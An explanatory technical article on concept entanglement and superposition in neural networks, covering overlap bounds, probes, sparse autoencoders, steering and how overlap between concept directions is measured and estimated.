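# Concept entanglement in neural networks: how it is measured and whether it changes with scale

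## What does it mean for concepts to be entangled in a network?

Concept entanglement is a lack of separation between the concepts that an artificial neural network represents. A concept is any property of the input or output that the network may represent, such as a verb being in the past tense, a review being positive, or a text being about science. When two concepts are entangled, a researcher who tries to read one from the network's internal state also picks up some of the other, or a researcher who changes one also changes the other. This makes it harder to understand a network or to control it by changing its internal state. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *Superposition Without Interference?* that interventions on a concept are reliable only if they leave the effects of other concepts largely unchanged.

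### Activations and concept directions

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. For each input, or each token (a word or piece of a word), the layer produces a list of m numbers called its activation. The number m is the layer's width, and each position in the list is a neuron.

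An activation is a point in a space of m dimensions, and much of the research on entanglement assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. A concept direction is the vector along which the network writes a concept's value, or along which something else reads it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

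The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. In the form that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give it, an activation h is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, with one term for each of d concepts.

Here wᵢ is the direction of concept i and fᵢ is its value on the current input, which is zero if the concept is absent. Only a small number k of the d concepts are active on any one input, so most terms are zero. Only the sum has to be linear, so each fᵢ can depend on the input in a very complicated way, as whether a review is positive can depend on its words.

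How far the hypothesis holds is unsettled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up a plane and has no single direction. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular network, layer, concept and set of inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. A claim that two concepts overlap assumes that both have directions in the layer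 under study, so it is subject to the same conditions.

### Rotated directions and overlapping directions

A layer with two neurons is enough to show overlap and what people often mistake for it. Suppose the layer represents past tense and positive sentiment, with values 3 and 1 on some input. In the simplest arrangement, each concept has its own neuron, so tense lies along (1, 0), sentiment lies along (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 1).

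If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, tense lies along (0.71, 0.71) and sentiment along (−0.71, 0.71). The same input then gives an activation of about (1.41, 2.83). Both neurons now respond to both concepts, which makes them polysemantic. Someone who inspected them one at a time would conclude that the layer had mixed tense with sentiment. But the two directions are still at right angles, so both original values can be recovered exactly. Multiplying the activation by the tense direction, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 3, and doing the same with the sentiment direction gives 1. A reverse rotation would restore the original activation.

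A layer that applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately treats the neuron axes differently from other directions, so Elhage and colleagues expect some pressure on concepts to line up with those axes. Even so, a polysemantic neuron is not by itself evidence that concept directions overlap.

Two directions 60 degrees apart do overlap. Leave tense along (1, 0) and put sentiment along (0.5, 0.87). The overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between the directions, is 0.5, where orthogonal directions would give zero. The activation for the same input is (3.5, 0.87). Reading along the tense direction now returns 3.5, and reading along the sentiment direction returns 2.5. Each reading contains the right value plus half of the other concept's value. This error is interference. In general, reading concept i along its own direction, if all directions have length one, gives

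fᵢ + (the sum, over every other active concept j, of fⱼ times the overlap of wᵢ and wⱼ),

so interference depends both on the angles and on which concepts happen to be active together.

Even this overlap need not destroy information. A reader who knows both directions can use a different vector for tense, (1, −0.58), which is orthogonal to the sentiment direction and returns exactly 3. This vector is about 15 percent longer than the original, so it amplifies any noise in the activation by the same factor. This correction works for every combination of values only because there are no more concepts than neurons. With a third concept in the same plane, no fixed set of reading vectors could cancel all the interference for all inputs.

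### Superposition

This crowding seems to be normal in networks. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes the common assumption that a language model's concepts greatly outnumber the dimensions of its layers, so its concept directions can at best be nearly orthogonal. In this arrangement, called superposition, a layer stores more recoverable concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

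A plane can contain a thousand directions, but they represent concepts only if the concepts' values can be recovered from the activations. Prieto and colleagues make this condition precise by requiring that a single decoder, meaning any rule that maps activations back to concept values, explain all but a small fraction of the variance of every concept in the set.

What makes recovery possible is that few concepts are active at once. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two concepts in one dimension. One concept adds 1 to the layer's only neuron and the other subtracts 1. The decoder reports the first concept if the number is positive, the second if it is negative, and neither if it is zero. It fails only when both concepts are active and cancel. If each is independently active on 5 percent of inputs, that happens once in 400 inputs, and the decoder explains about 95 percent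 of each concept's variance. The best purely linear decoder explains half, however rare the concepts are. A weak result from a linear reader can therefore coexist with a concept that a nonlinear reader recovers well. (How much overlap superposition forces on a layer of given width is a question with exact answers, which the next section derives.)

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

In these small examples the directions are known. In a trained network a researcher has to estimate them, and two methods dominate.

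A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one labelled concept from a network's activations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the example of a network stopped at the last word of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table …". A linear probe for grammatical number is a set of weights chosen so that the weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold when the subject is plural. Training the probe requires labels, so someone must think of the concept in advance. A well-known weakness of the method is that the probe may detect something that merely accompanies plural subjects, or something the network never uses.

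A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train, without labels, to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation h into n numbers, z = σ(Uh + b), where U and b are learned and the function σ sets most of the numbers to zero. Its decoder reconstructs the activation as Dz + c, where D and c are also learned. Each of the n dictionary entries is called a latent and has its own activation (a number in z) and its own decoder direction (a column of D). Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises large values in z or permits only a fixed number of non-zero values.

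Two settings describe an SAE. The dictionary size n is the number of latents, which the researcher chooses, often as a multiple of the layer's width, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The average number of active latents indicates how sparse the description is. Miller and colleagues use 65,536 latents, with 20 active at a time. Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what an SAE learns and for what the network represents; *Gemma Scope* (2024) adopted "latent" for the former. The distinction matters because a latent may correspond to one concept, a fragment of one, or a blend of several.

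In steering, the researcher changes the activation along a concept direction, rather than reading the concept from it, and observes how the network's behaviour changes. The usual method, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes it, is to take the difference between activations on examples with and without the concept and add that vector while the network runs. In Levine's sentence, a vector steers towards the plural if adding it makes "are" more probable relative to "is". Researchers can also steer with an SAE by setting a latent to a high value and decoding the result.

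Overlap also affects steering. In the 60-degree example, adding two units along the tense direction raises the sentiment reading by one unit, provided that sentiment is read along the sentiment direction. This condition matters because the best direction for detecting a concept may be the wrong one for changing it. *Parasite Features* (2026) separates directions that discriminate between inputs from directions that steer outputs, and allows for a direction that changes the number of an output verb without distinguishing singular from plural inputs.

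### Three senses of entanglement

Researchers use "entangled" for at least three conditions, and each has its own kind of evidence.

Geometric entanglement means that concept directions overlap. Researchers measure it by the angles between these directions. Once they have the directions, they can compute the angles without running the network on new inputs or altering its behaviour.

Predictive entanglement means that one readout (a neuron, probe or latent) carries information about several concepts. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), this arises in probes when concepts occur together in the data. An estimate of one concept then includes part of the contribution of the others, and a concept the network never used can look important because it is correlated with one it did use.

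Causal entanglement means that changing one concept changes others. Evidence for it must come from an intervention. The usual summary measure is selectivity, which compares an intervention's effect on its target concept with its effect on all other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) insist on separating this evidence from predictive evidence. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish between a network forming a representation and using one.

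The three do not always occur together. For example, a layer might have one direction for positive versus negative sentiment and another for whether the topic is science or sport.

Suppose first that a network represents tone and topic along orthogonal directions, but that 90 percent of the texts are either cheerful science writing or gloomy sports writing. Knowing the tone then lets you predict the topic nine times out of ten. The concepts are predictively entangled because they are correlated in the texts, even though their directions don't overlap. If later layers read each concept along its own direction, changing the activations along the tone direction doesn't affect the topic those layers read. The correlation can still mislead a researcher, because a probe trained to detect topic from noisy activations on those texts will rely partly on tone.

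Tone and topic can be causally entangled even when their directions are orthogonal and the texts are balanced so that tone carries no information about topic. Suppose the network's later layers decide what to write about by adding half of the tone value to the topic value, which the network could have learned from unbalanced training text. Steering the tone upwards would then push the output towards science. Only an intervention would reveal this, because neither the angle between the directions nor an attempt to predict topic from tone would show any entanglement.

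In the final case, the tone and topic directions are 60 degrees apart, the texts are balanced, and the later layers read each concept with a corrected vector like the one for tense above. The directions overlap heavily, but the entanglement is purely geometric and harmless, because the corrected reading of tone carries no information about topic, and moving the activation along the tone direction doesn't change the corrected reading of topic.

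These cases are idealized. In a crowded layer, the three conditions probably tend to occur together, because corrected readings can no longer remove all the interference. Still, none of the conditions implies another. A small angle between two directions suggests that steering may have side effects, and a successful pair of probes suggests that it may not, but neither is conclusive.

### Three quantities that can grow

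"Scale" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to three kinds of growth. The network can have wider layers (a larger m), more layers, or both. It can represent more concepts (a larger d), even at the same width, for example if training on more varied text leads it to represent finer distinctions. A researcher can also fit a larger dictionary to the network (a larger n).

The network's width and the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are known, but nobody knows how many concepts a trained language model contains. Shi and colleagues stress that the dictionary size is a setting, not a count of the model's concepts. Enlarging the dictionary changes the description of the network without changing its activations or behaviour, and it can make the description worse by spreading one concept over several latents. Widening the network gives the concepts more room, but whether they overlap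 less depends on how many additional concepts the wider network represents.

The number of activation dimensions and the number of dictionary latents also tend to increase together. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* mainly studies two small language models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Dictionaries eight times as wide as the activations would have 4,096 latents for the first model and 8,192 for the second. If the larger model's latents then looked cleaner, we couldn't tell from the comparison alone whether the network had separated its concepts better or the larger dictionary had described them better.

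## How much must concepts overlap when they outnumber the dimensions?

A layer of width m has at most m mutually orthogonal directions. If it represents more than m concepts, each along its own direction, some directions must overlap. The smallest possible overlap depends only on the number of concepts d and the width m, and it is small in a wide layer. The harm the overlap does depends much more on k, the number of concepts active at once, and on the method of reading them.

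### Signal and cross-talk

A linear readout of concept i multiplies the activation h by a vector vᵢ, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which is written vᵢ · h. Replacing h by the weighted sum of concept directions gives

vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) fᵢ + (the sum, over every other concept j, of (vᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ).

The first term is the signal, the concept's value multiplied by a gain, vᵢ · wᵢ, which should equal one. The rest is cross-talk, which causes interference. Shi and colleagues add a term for anything in the activation that belongs to no concept. The earlier formula for interference is the special case where vᵢ = wᵢ and all directions have length one, so the gain is one and the cross-talk coefficients are the overlaps.

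### The smallest possible overlap

The minimum follows from an argument about the d × d matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is the overlap of wᵢ and wⱼ. Each direction overlaps completely with itself, so the diagonal entries are all one and add up to d. The matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes, must also add up to d. At most m of them differ from zero, because the directions have only m coordinates. The sum of their squares is therefore smallest when m eigenvalues each equal d/m, which gives m × (d/m)², or d²/m.

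The squared eigenvalues also have the same sum as the squared entries of G. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different concepts:

the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j is at least d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m.

Three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the other two, reach this minimum. Each of the six ordered pairs has an overlap of −0.5, so the squared overlaps add up to 1.5, which is 3 × (3 − 2)/2.

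There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs, so dividing by that number gives the smallest possible average of the squared overlaps. At least one pair must reach the average, which means that

the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, the simplest of a family of bounds that *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) describes geometrically. For a million concepts, it is about 0.031 at width 1,024 and 0.016 at width 4,096. These overlaps correspond to angles of 88.2 and 89.1 degrees, so the bound does not rule out every pair of concepts being within two degrees of a right angle.

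Once d exceeds m, corrected readout vectors like the one for tense can't bring the total squared cross-talk below the minimum either. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the squared cross-talk coefficients of any linear readout with gain one add up to at least d(d − m)/m. The gain has to be fixed because shrinking a readout vector would shrink the cross-talk and the signal together.

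A layer can also reach the minimum total overlap without separating its concepts well. Borobia and colleagues construct a layer that repeats the same m orthogonal directions several times, so that every concept has exactly the same direction as at least one other. Its total overlap is the minimum possible, but no decoder can tell which of the concepts on a shared direction is active. The formula constrains the average overlap, and individual pairs can overlap far more.

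### Random directions as a baseline

Random concept directions come close to the minimum overlap on average, so a network doesn't need to arrange them carefully. The squared entries of a random direction of length one add up to one, and all m entries have the same distribution, so each squared entry averages 1/m. Any fixed direction can serve as a coordinate axis, so its squared overlap with a random direction also averages 1/m. The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is therefore 1/√m, which for a million concepts at width 1,024 is only 0.05 percent above the Welch bound.

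A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, so the pair with the largest overlap is much further from a right angle than a typical pair. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, proved that the largest overlap among d random directions in m dimensions approaches 2√(ln d/m) when ln d is small compared with m. For a million concepts, this gives 0.23 at width 1,024 and 0.12 at width 4,096. Their more detailed limit law gives a slightly lower median for the largest overlap, about 0.22 and 0.11, which is about seven times the typical overlap at each width.

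| Width (m) | Concepts (d) | Welch bound | Typical overlap, random directions | Largest overlap, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 thousand | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 1 million | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.23 |
| 1,024 | 1 billion | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.28 |
| 4,096 | 10 thousand | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 1 million | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.14 |

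When d is much larger than m, the ratio (d − m)/(d − 1) is close to one, so the Welch bound is close to 1/√m. Adding concepts then barely changes the typical overlap, and the largest overlap grows only with the square root of ln d. Doubling the width reduces every overlap figure for random directions by about 30 percent.

Adding active concepts has a much larger effect. If values lie between −1 and 1 and directions are random, each active concept changes the reading of another by an amount that averages zero and has a variance of at most 1/m, where m is the width. These errors partly cancel and their variances add, so the variance of the interference from k active concepts is at most k/m, as Vompa (2026) shows in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. The interference is typically about √(k/m), the same order that *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives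 for a readout vector of length one. With 20 active concepts, this is 0.14 at width 1,024 and 0.07 at width 4,096.

The total number of concepts still matters, because each inactive concept is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose active concepts have the value 1 and a reader counts a concept as present if its reading exceeds 0.5. At width 1,024, interference must reach 3.6 times its typical size to cause a false alarm. If interference follows a normal distribution, this happens about once in 6,000 readings. With a million concepts, that produces about 170 false alarms on every input, compared with 20 concepts that are actually present. At width 4,096, interference must reach 7.2 times its typical size, and the same calculation gives less than one false alarm in a million inputs. Because large errors become rare so quickly as width grows, a modest increase in width makes up for a very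 large increase in the number of concepts.

### Two concepts in one dimension

Detecting a concept is easier than recovering its value, which can depend on whether the readout is linear or nonlinear. The earlier example shows why, with two concepts sharing one neuron so that h = f₁ − f₂, and each concept independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0.

A ReLU readout of the first concept, ReLU(h), errs only when both concepts are active. That has probability p², so its average squared error is p². The variance of the concept is p(1 − p). The share of that variance which the readout explains, R², is therefore

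R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.99 if each concept is active on 1 percent of inputs, and it approaches one as the concepts become rarer.

The best linear readout of the first concept is p + h/2. When only the first concept is active, it returns slightly more than 0.5 instead of 1. When only the second is active, it returns slightly more than −0.5 instead of 0. A steeper slope would reduce the first error and increase the second. The two concepts contribute equally to the variance of h, so the best linear readout explains only half of the variance of each. Making the concepts rarer reduces the average error, but it reduces their variance in the same proportion.

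The result extends to larger layers. Shi and colleagues derive a bound for all linear readouts. For independent concepts of equal variance, it implies an average R² of at most m/d, the width divided by the number of concepts. With a million concepts, that is 0.1 percent at width 1,024 and 0.4 percent at width 4,096. This is compatible with the near-perfect detection at width 4,096 above, because R² compares the error with the variance of the concept, and a rare concept has very little variance. If 20 of a million concepts are active at a time, each has a variance of about 0.00002. An error of 0.07 on every input has a mean square of about 0.005, which is about 250 times that variance, but the error is still far too small to move a reading across a threshold of 0.5.

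A nonlinear readout has limits too. With three concept directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU exactly recovers any concept that is active alone, because the other two readings are negative and it sets them to zero. But if all three concepts are active with equal values, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no concepts. No decoder can distinguish these two inputs, so recovery depends on which combinations of concepts occur.

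### When training produces overlap

These constructions show what is possible, not what a network learns. Elhage and colleagues tested the latter in their 2022 toy model, a small network that has to squeeze d artificial concepts through m dimensions and reconstruct them. Each concept's value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network computes the activation h = Wf, where f is the list of concept values and the columns of W are the concept directions. It then reads each concept along its own direction, adds a learned bias b and applies a ReLU:

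f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

Training minimises the squared difference between f and f′, giving each concept a weight, its importance, that the researchers choose.

Without the ReLU, the network gives each of the m most important concepts its own orthogonal direction and drops the rest, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as concepts are often active. In an experiment with five concepts and two dimensions, the two most important concepts each got their own dimension when concepts were often active. At 80 percent sparsity, the network represented four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it represented all five in a pentagon.

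The loss explains why. For the linear version it is roughly proportional to

(the sum over i of Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)²) + (the sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(wⱼ · wᵢ)²),

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. The first part rewards the network for representing concepts, and the second penalises overlap so heavily that sharing never pays. With the ReLU, when a single concept i is active with the value 1, the penalty for its effect on concept j becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps now cost nothing on such inputs, and a negative bias can remove the cost of small positive ones. Much of the remaining cost comes from inputs on which several concepts are active, and these become rarer as sparsity rises.

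In the one-dimensional example, storing both concepts gives a total average squared error of 2p², while storing one and always reading the other as zero gives p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half. In the toy model, where importance can differ, Elhage and colleagues varied the second concept's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much and trained ten networks at each setting. They found sharp boundaries between dropping the second concept, storing it opposite the first, and giving it the dimension to itself.

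Later work confirms that concepts share dimensions only when dimensions are scarce and the concepts are sparse enough. In the replication in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), concepts never shared dimensions in networks that had one for each concept, at any of seven sparsity levels. With twice as many concepts as dimensions, 74 percent of the concepts shared dimensions at a sparsity of only 0.3. With four or eight times as many, the shift to sharing came at a higher sparsity, near 0.6. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also identifies an intermediate state, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions but still drops some.

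When applying the bounds, d has to be the number of concepts the layer represents, which can change with the layer's width. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 30 dimensions on 400 equally important concepts. They found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of concepts learned, as long as many more were available, so the number of dimensions per concept stayed the same. All of these experiments use independent concepts, though, and correlations between concepts change how the network arranges them.

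### How much width is enough?

The toy model's results describe what training finds on average over its inputs. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) instead require accuracy on every input. They fix one set of directions and one set of linear readout vectors for all d concepts. Every reading must then be within ε of the concept's true value whenever at most k concepts are active, whatever their values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order k² log d is sufficient and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows nearly quadratically with k but only logarithmically with d, so for a fixed k the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the width.

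The sufficient width comes from a worst-case bound on the error. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, k active concepts can't produce an error larger than ε, even if their contributions to the reading all have the same sign. Random directions meet this condition at a width of order (log d)/(ε/k)², which is k² log d/ε².

Proving that so much width is necessary is harder, because the readout vectors can differ from the concept directions. Garg and colleagues show that concept directions can point almost the same way and still allow accurate readings. Their construction adds one large vector to every concept direction and another, nearly orthogonal to it, to every readout vector. The concept directions now overlap heavily, but the cross-talk stays small, because the shared part of the directions barely registers in any readout. (If all the vectors must have lengths close to one, this is no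 longer possible, and accurate reading does require nearly orthogonal concept directions.)

The proof therefore uses the cross-talk coefficients vᵢ · wⱼ. If a layer is too narrow, any sufficiently large group of concepts must contain a pair whose coefficient is larger than ε/k in absolute value. It follows by a counting argument that some concept's readout has coefficients this large with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these coefficients have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly those k concepts causes an error of more than ε in the readout.

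Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't avoid this requirement when concepts are either present or absent. They never reverse the order of two readings, so they can't correct cases where an input without the concept gives a higher reading than an input with it. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where the ReLU reduced the average error but still failed when both concepts were active.

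Compressed sensing, an older branch of signal processing, achieves a much smaller width by allowing a more powerful decoder. From all the lists of concept values that would produce a given activation, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable concept directions, such as random ones, this recovers every list of k active concepts exactly at a width of order k log(d/k). The guarantee still covers every combination of k concepts, so the reduction in width comes from the decoder. A fixed readout vector has to tolerate cross-talk from every possible set of active concepts, whereas this decoder works out which concepts are active on each input and accounts for their contributions jointly. This requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, which a single linear readout can't do.

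Vompa keeps the linear readout and weakens the guarantee. The calculation fixes the set of active concepts, draws all d concept directions at random, independently of that set and of the concepts' values, and asks how likely the readings are to be accurate. Without other noise, all d readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

This is linear in k because the interference from randomly oriented concepts mostly cancels. Its typical size is √(k/m), so keeping it below ε requires a width of order k/ε². Garg and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which all k errors have the same sign and add up to about k/√m. Keeping that total below ε requires a width of order k²/ε². Both results include the logarithm of d because the bound has to hold for many readings or pairs at once.

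For a million concepts, 20 of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 3,100. The random construction of Garg and colleagues gives about 103,000, although its 1 percent is the chance of drawing a set of directions that lacks the guarantee. With 40 active concepts, the widths are about 6,100 and 413,000. These widths are sufficient, but a better arrangement might need less. Vompa's formula also allows some combinations of active concepts to fail, as long as they are rare among the inputs.

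The formula assumes that the directions are independent of which concepts occur together. This is doubtful for a trained language model, because training shapes the directions on data in which some concepts regularly appear together. A network could need less width than the formula requires if it kept such concepts nearly orthogonal, and more if it placed them close together. Vompa tested the formula in simulations with up to 4,096 concepts, 512 dimensions and 24 active concepts, and the observed failure rates approached the predicted ones as failures became rare. These simulations also used random directions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

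## How is overlap between concept directions measured?

A layer with many concepts has too many pairwise overlaps to inspect one by one, so researchers summarize them in one or two numbers. Different summaries can rank the same layers differently. In a trained network, every summary also depends on how researchers estimate the directions and how they define a right angle.

### Three summaries of the same overlaps

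The toy network of Elhage and colleagues learned to represent five sparse concepts in two dimensions as directions in a regular pentagon. If each direction has length one, its overlap is 0.31 with the two directions 72 degrees away and −0.81 with the two 144 degrees away.

The mean squared cosine averages the squared overlaps over all pairs of different concepts:

(1/(d(d − 1))) × (the sum over all i ≠ j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²).

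In the pentagon, half the squared cosines are 0.095 and half are 0.655, so their mean is 0.375, the lowest possible for five directions in a plane. The mean is useful for measuring typical interference because the variances of many small errors add up, but it can be low even when a few pairs overlap almost completely.

The mean maximum absolute cosine looks only at each concept's worst partner:

(1/d) × (the sum over i of the largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| with j ≠ i).

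This measure is zero only when all the directions are orthogonal, and it is 0.81 for the pentagon. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses it to describe how crowded the directions are in its artificial test data. The measure is the same whether a concept has one close neighbour or a hundred.

Capacity, which *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced, is the fraction of a dimension that a concept has to itself. It divides the concept's squared overlap with itself by its total squared overlap with all directions, including its own:

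Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / (the sum over all j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²).

For each pentagon direction, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.375 = 2.5, so the capacity is 0.4. A concept orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1, and the capacities in a layer never add up to more than m. The pentagon's five capacities add up to 2, the full dimension of the plane.

The three summaries can disagree sharply:

| Arrangement | Mean squared cosine | Mean maximum absolute cosine | Capacity of each concept |
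|---|---|---|---|
| Regular pentagon in a plane | 0.375 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Two opposite directions in one dimension | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 concepts in 500 identical pairs, width 500 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 random directions, width 500 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The identical pairs score as better separated than the random directions on mean squared cosine and capacity. Only the mean maximum shows the problem with shared directions that Borobia and colleagues pointed out. All three summaries discard the sign of the overlap. Two opposite directions therefore get the worst possible score on both cosine measures, although a ReLU can separate them, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

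Capacity also depends on the lengths of the directions, which do not affect cosines. Two directions of length one, 60 degrees apart, each have a capacity of 0.8. If the second doubles in length, its capacity rises to 0.94 and the first's falls to 0.5, because the longer direction interferes more with the first. Shi and colleagues caution that capacity describes only geometry. It does not determine how accurately a decoder can recover the concept or whether the network uses it.

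### Concepts that occupy several dimensions

A cosine compares two directions, but some concepts occupy a plane or a larger subspace, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in a plane. Principal angles compare such subspaces. If the columns of P form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of Q form one for the other, the singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles. The largest is the highest cosine between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later value is the highest cosine between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspaces. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if the largest cosine is at most δ.

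For concepts with one dimension each, the only principal angle is the ordinary angle between two lines. In the pentagon, it is 72 degrees for half the pairs and 36 degrees for the others, because a line has no sign and 144 degrees between two directions is therefore 36 degrees between their lines. If the five directions are instead five values of a single circular concept, that concept fills the plane and there is no overlap between concepts to measure.

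Many SAE latents that point in similar directions may represent a single concept. Engels and colleagues expect this for circular concepts, so they link latents whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and examine each connected group as a possible multidimensional concept. In GPT-2, a small language model, this method found circles for days, months and years. Counting those latents as separate concepts would have suggested strong entanglement.

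Principal angles give an incomplete measure of overlap. Two planes that share one line but are otherwise perpendicular have principal angles with cosines of 1 and 0. The largest cosine suggests complete overlap, while the average suggests partial overlap. Neither shows how much the concepts' values vary along the shared line.

### Why estimates of a direction disagree

The simplest estimate of a concept direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. This is the usual steering vector. Researchers also use the weights of a probe or the decoder direction of an SAE latent.

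These methods can disagree even with unlimited data. For example, if tense and sentiment again lie along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) and vary independently, the differences of means recover these directions, which have a cosine of 0.5. The weights of an accurate tense probe approach a multiple of the corrected reading vector from that example, (1, −0.58), and those of an accurate sentiment probe approach a multiple of (0, 1). The cosine between the probes is −0.5, which has the opposite sign, although neither result is an error.

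A difference of means and a probe can give different directions for the same concept. The difference of means estimates how the concept changes the network's activations, while the probe estimates how to detect the concept from them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats the two as different kinds of mathematical object stored in the same format. If one neuron's output doubles and the next layer halves its weights on that neuron, the network computes the same function, but the difference of means doubles in that coordinate and the probe's weight halves. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows the effect in a simulation where a concept lies along one of two axes. Multiplying the values on that axis by 1,000 shrank the probe's weight on it, so the probe turned away from the concept's direction.

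In language models, how much the two estimates disagree varies with the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine between the two estimates was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the activations of the positive and negative examples overlapped more.

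Differences of means can make orthogonal concept directions appear to overlap when the concepts occur together. In the earlier example, 90 percent of texts are cheerful science writing or gloomy sports writing, in equal numbers. Cheerful texts are about science 90 percent of the time and gloomy texts 10 percent, so the difference of means for tone includes 0.8 times the topic direction. Likewise, the difference for topic includes 0.8 times the tone direction. If the true directions are orthogonal and equally long, the two estimates have a cosine of 0.98. Balanced examples, or pairs of texts that differ in only one concept, avoid this error.

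The decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), like differences of means, describe how concepts contribute to the activation, while its encoder weights are more like probes. Latents that represent fragments of one concept can have high cosine similarity with each other, so a summary statistic over all latents can change with dictionary size alone.

### Sampling noise and the split-half check

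With limited data, even two estimates of the same direction differ. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates how much they differ when each estimate is a difference of means. Suppose a researcher has N examples with the concept and N without it. Activations scatter around each group's average with standard deviation σ in each of m dimensions, and the two averages are a distance ρσ apart. The researcher splits both groups in half, then computes one difference of means from the first halves and another from the second halves.

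The errors in the two estimates are independent, so their expected dot product is the squared true distance, ρ²σ². The expected squared length of each estimate is larger, ρ²σ² + 4mσ²/N, because errors in all m dimensions add to it. The expected cosine is therefore approximately

1/(1 + 4m/(Nρ²)).

Varshney tested the formula on six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model of width 1,536, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. Agreement between the half-sample estimates ranged from 0.98 to 0.99, and the formula was accurate to within 0.001.

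When a researcher compares two different concepts, independent errors pull the cosine towards zero, so noisy estimates make concepts look better separated than they are. There is a standard correction, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to correlations:

observed value = true value × √(r₁r₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are reliabilities, meaning the expected agreement between two independent estimates of the same quantity from full-size samples. If estimates from two halves of a sample have an agreement of r, the reliability of the full-sample estimate is 2r/(1 + r). For example, if the half-sample agreement is 0.5 for each of two concepts, both reliabilities are 0.67, and a true cosine of 0.6 will appear as about 0.4.

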